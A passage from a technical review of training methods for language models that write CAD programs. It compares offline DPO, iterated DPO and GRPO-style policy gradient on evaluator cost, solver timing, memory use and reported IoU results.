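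In Autodesk's study, both explanations probably contribute, along with the richer reward. The samples were much older than in the semi-online runs, so staleness is a likely cause, but the results for expert iteration and ReMax show that it was not the only cause. In cadrille, the age and number of the samples changed together with the loss. Neither study ran online DPO. Adding it to cadrille, with 16 new programs per part and the same rewards, would show how much of the five-to-nine-point deficit remains when only the loss differs.

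### What each method costs

Offline DPO needs the fewest runs of a slow evaluator, but the number of runs varies more between studies than between methods. Each figure below is the product of the reported numbers of prompts, samples and passes, and counts each design once. The last row is for *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to build a part one operation at a time and tries 32 candidates for each operation.

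| System | Training | Evaluator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy designs | Offline DPO | 5,000 per model |
| CADFusion | Iterated DPO, five rounds | 25,000 |
| Ortho2CAD | Policy gradient | 110,000 |
| cadrille | DPO | 265,000 |
| cadrille | Policy gradient | 17 million |
| CADENA | Policy gradient | up to 26 million |

Joglekar and colleagues ran the kernel fewer times for their policy gradient than Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues did for DPO. Repeating DPO over several rounds also removes much of its saving in solver runs. Autodesk's two rounds took 16 solver runs per sketch, as many as two passes of GRPO with groups of eight would take if both methods covered the same sketches.

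The timing of the runs can matter more than the total. Fusion's solver takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on an average sketch, but tens of seconds on a hard one. Even with a two-second limit, Casey and colleagues needed about three days on eight GPUs for one pass of training, and about half of that time was spent running the solver and converting tokens back into constraints. In Kabisov and colleagues' system, execution takes up most of the time needed to generate training data. They limit this time by scoring each candidate operation immediately instead of finishing the part from every candidate.

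The case for the semi-online schedule is stronger when simulations are slow. If each simulation takes ten minutes and training uses 1,000 updates with 512 outputs each, online training has to wait at least ten minutes before every update, so it takes about a week however many machines are available. If the policy instead samples every 100 updates, 51,200 simulations can run in parallel. With 5,120 machines, each set takes 100 minutes and all ten take about 17 hours. Both schedules run the same total number of simulations. Offline DPO can also reduce that total by making many passes over one set of results and reusing it to test other settings, although repeated passes risk the over-training seen with two stored samples in cadrille.

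Policy gradient methods can also use this schedule. *SPOGW* (2025) trains a model to write workflows whose scores depend on running code and calling outside services. A single call that hangs would halt online training, so the method collects and scores a batch of samples first, applies a GRPO-style loss to it, and repeats. Like iterated DPO, it trades some freshness for robustness. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided using GRPO with this schedule because the theory behind its correction for old samples is unclear, so their results don't show how quickly GRPO's performance drops as samples age.

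DPO no longer has a clear memory advantage. A DPO update needs only two outputs per prompt, while GRPO normally needs the whole group. But cadrille's online method keeps just four of its 16 programs for the update, and CADENA keeps two of 32. The reference model's log-probabilities can be computed in advance only for stored outputs, so DPO on new outputs needs that model throughout training. The policy gradient methods in Ortho2CAD, cadrille and CADENA drop the KL penalty, so they need no reference model.

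### Current practice

Recent work on CAD programs has largely moved to GRPO and related methods. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, use a reward that combines IoU with a score from GPT-4o and is zero if the code does not run. Training with this reward raised IoU from 64.5% to 78.7% when the inputs were detailed specifications. Kabisov and colleagues used about 4,000 training shapes and no reference programs. On a difficult set of mechanical parts, they raised IoU from 75.2% to 88.2% and cut invalid results from 12.0% to 0.7%.

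A smaller budget can work too. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, trained a two-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with four samples per image, but the improvement depended on the reward. With a reward of IoU plus a bonus for valid code, GRPO slightly lowered the model's IoU, from 0.717 after fine-tuning to 0.700. IoU rose to 0.734 only when they added a reward for matching structural features of the reference program, such as symmetry and the types of operation. Many datasets lack the reference programs this reward needs.

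None of these three systems was compared with DPO, so their choice of GRPO is evidence of what researchers prefer but doesn't show how well DPO would have done with the same samples. The preference is easy to understand when a kernel returns a graded score in a fraction of a second.

DPO is still used where online sampling is expensive, or as one of several training stages. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks that take many steps per attempt. To avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning, it samples several attempts per task, has a language model score them, and pairs each of the best two with each of the worst two, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The Allen Institute for AI's open general-purpose models Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) both use DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

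An evaluator can also improve designs without training the model that writes them. Joglekar and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a commercial model, write a program, repair it if it failed to run, and revise it twice after comparing drawings of the result with the original. On Fusion 360 parts, 100 hours of reinforcement learning on four GPUs raised the IoU of their own eight-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.56. GPT-5.5 reached 0.74 on its first attempt and 0.82 after revision, and its revised programs beat the trained model's on all four test sets.
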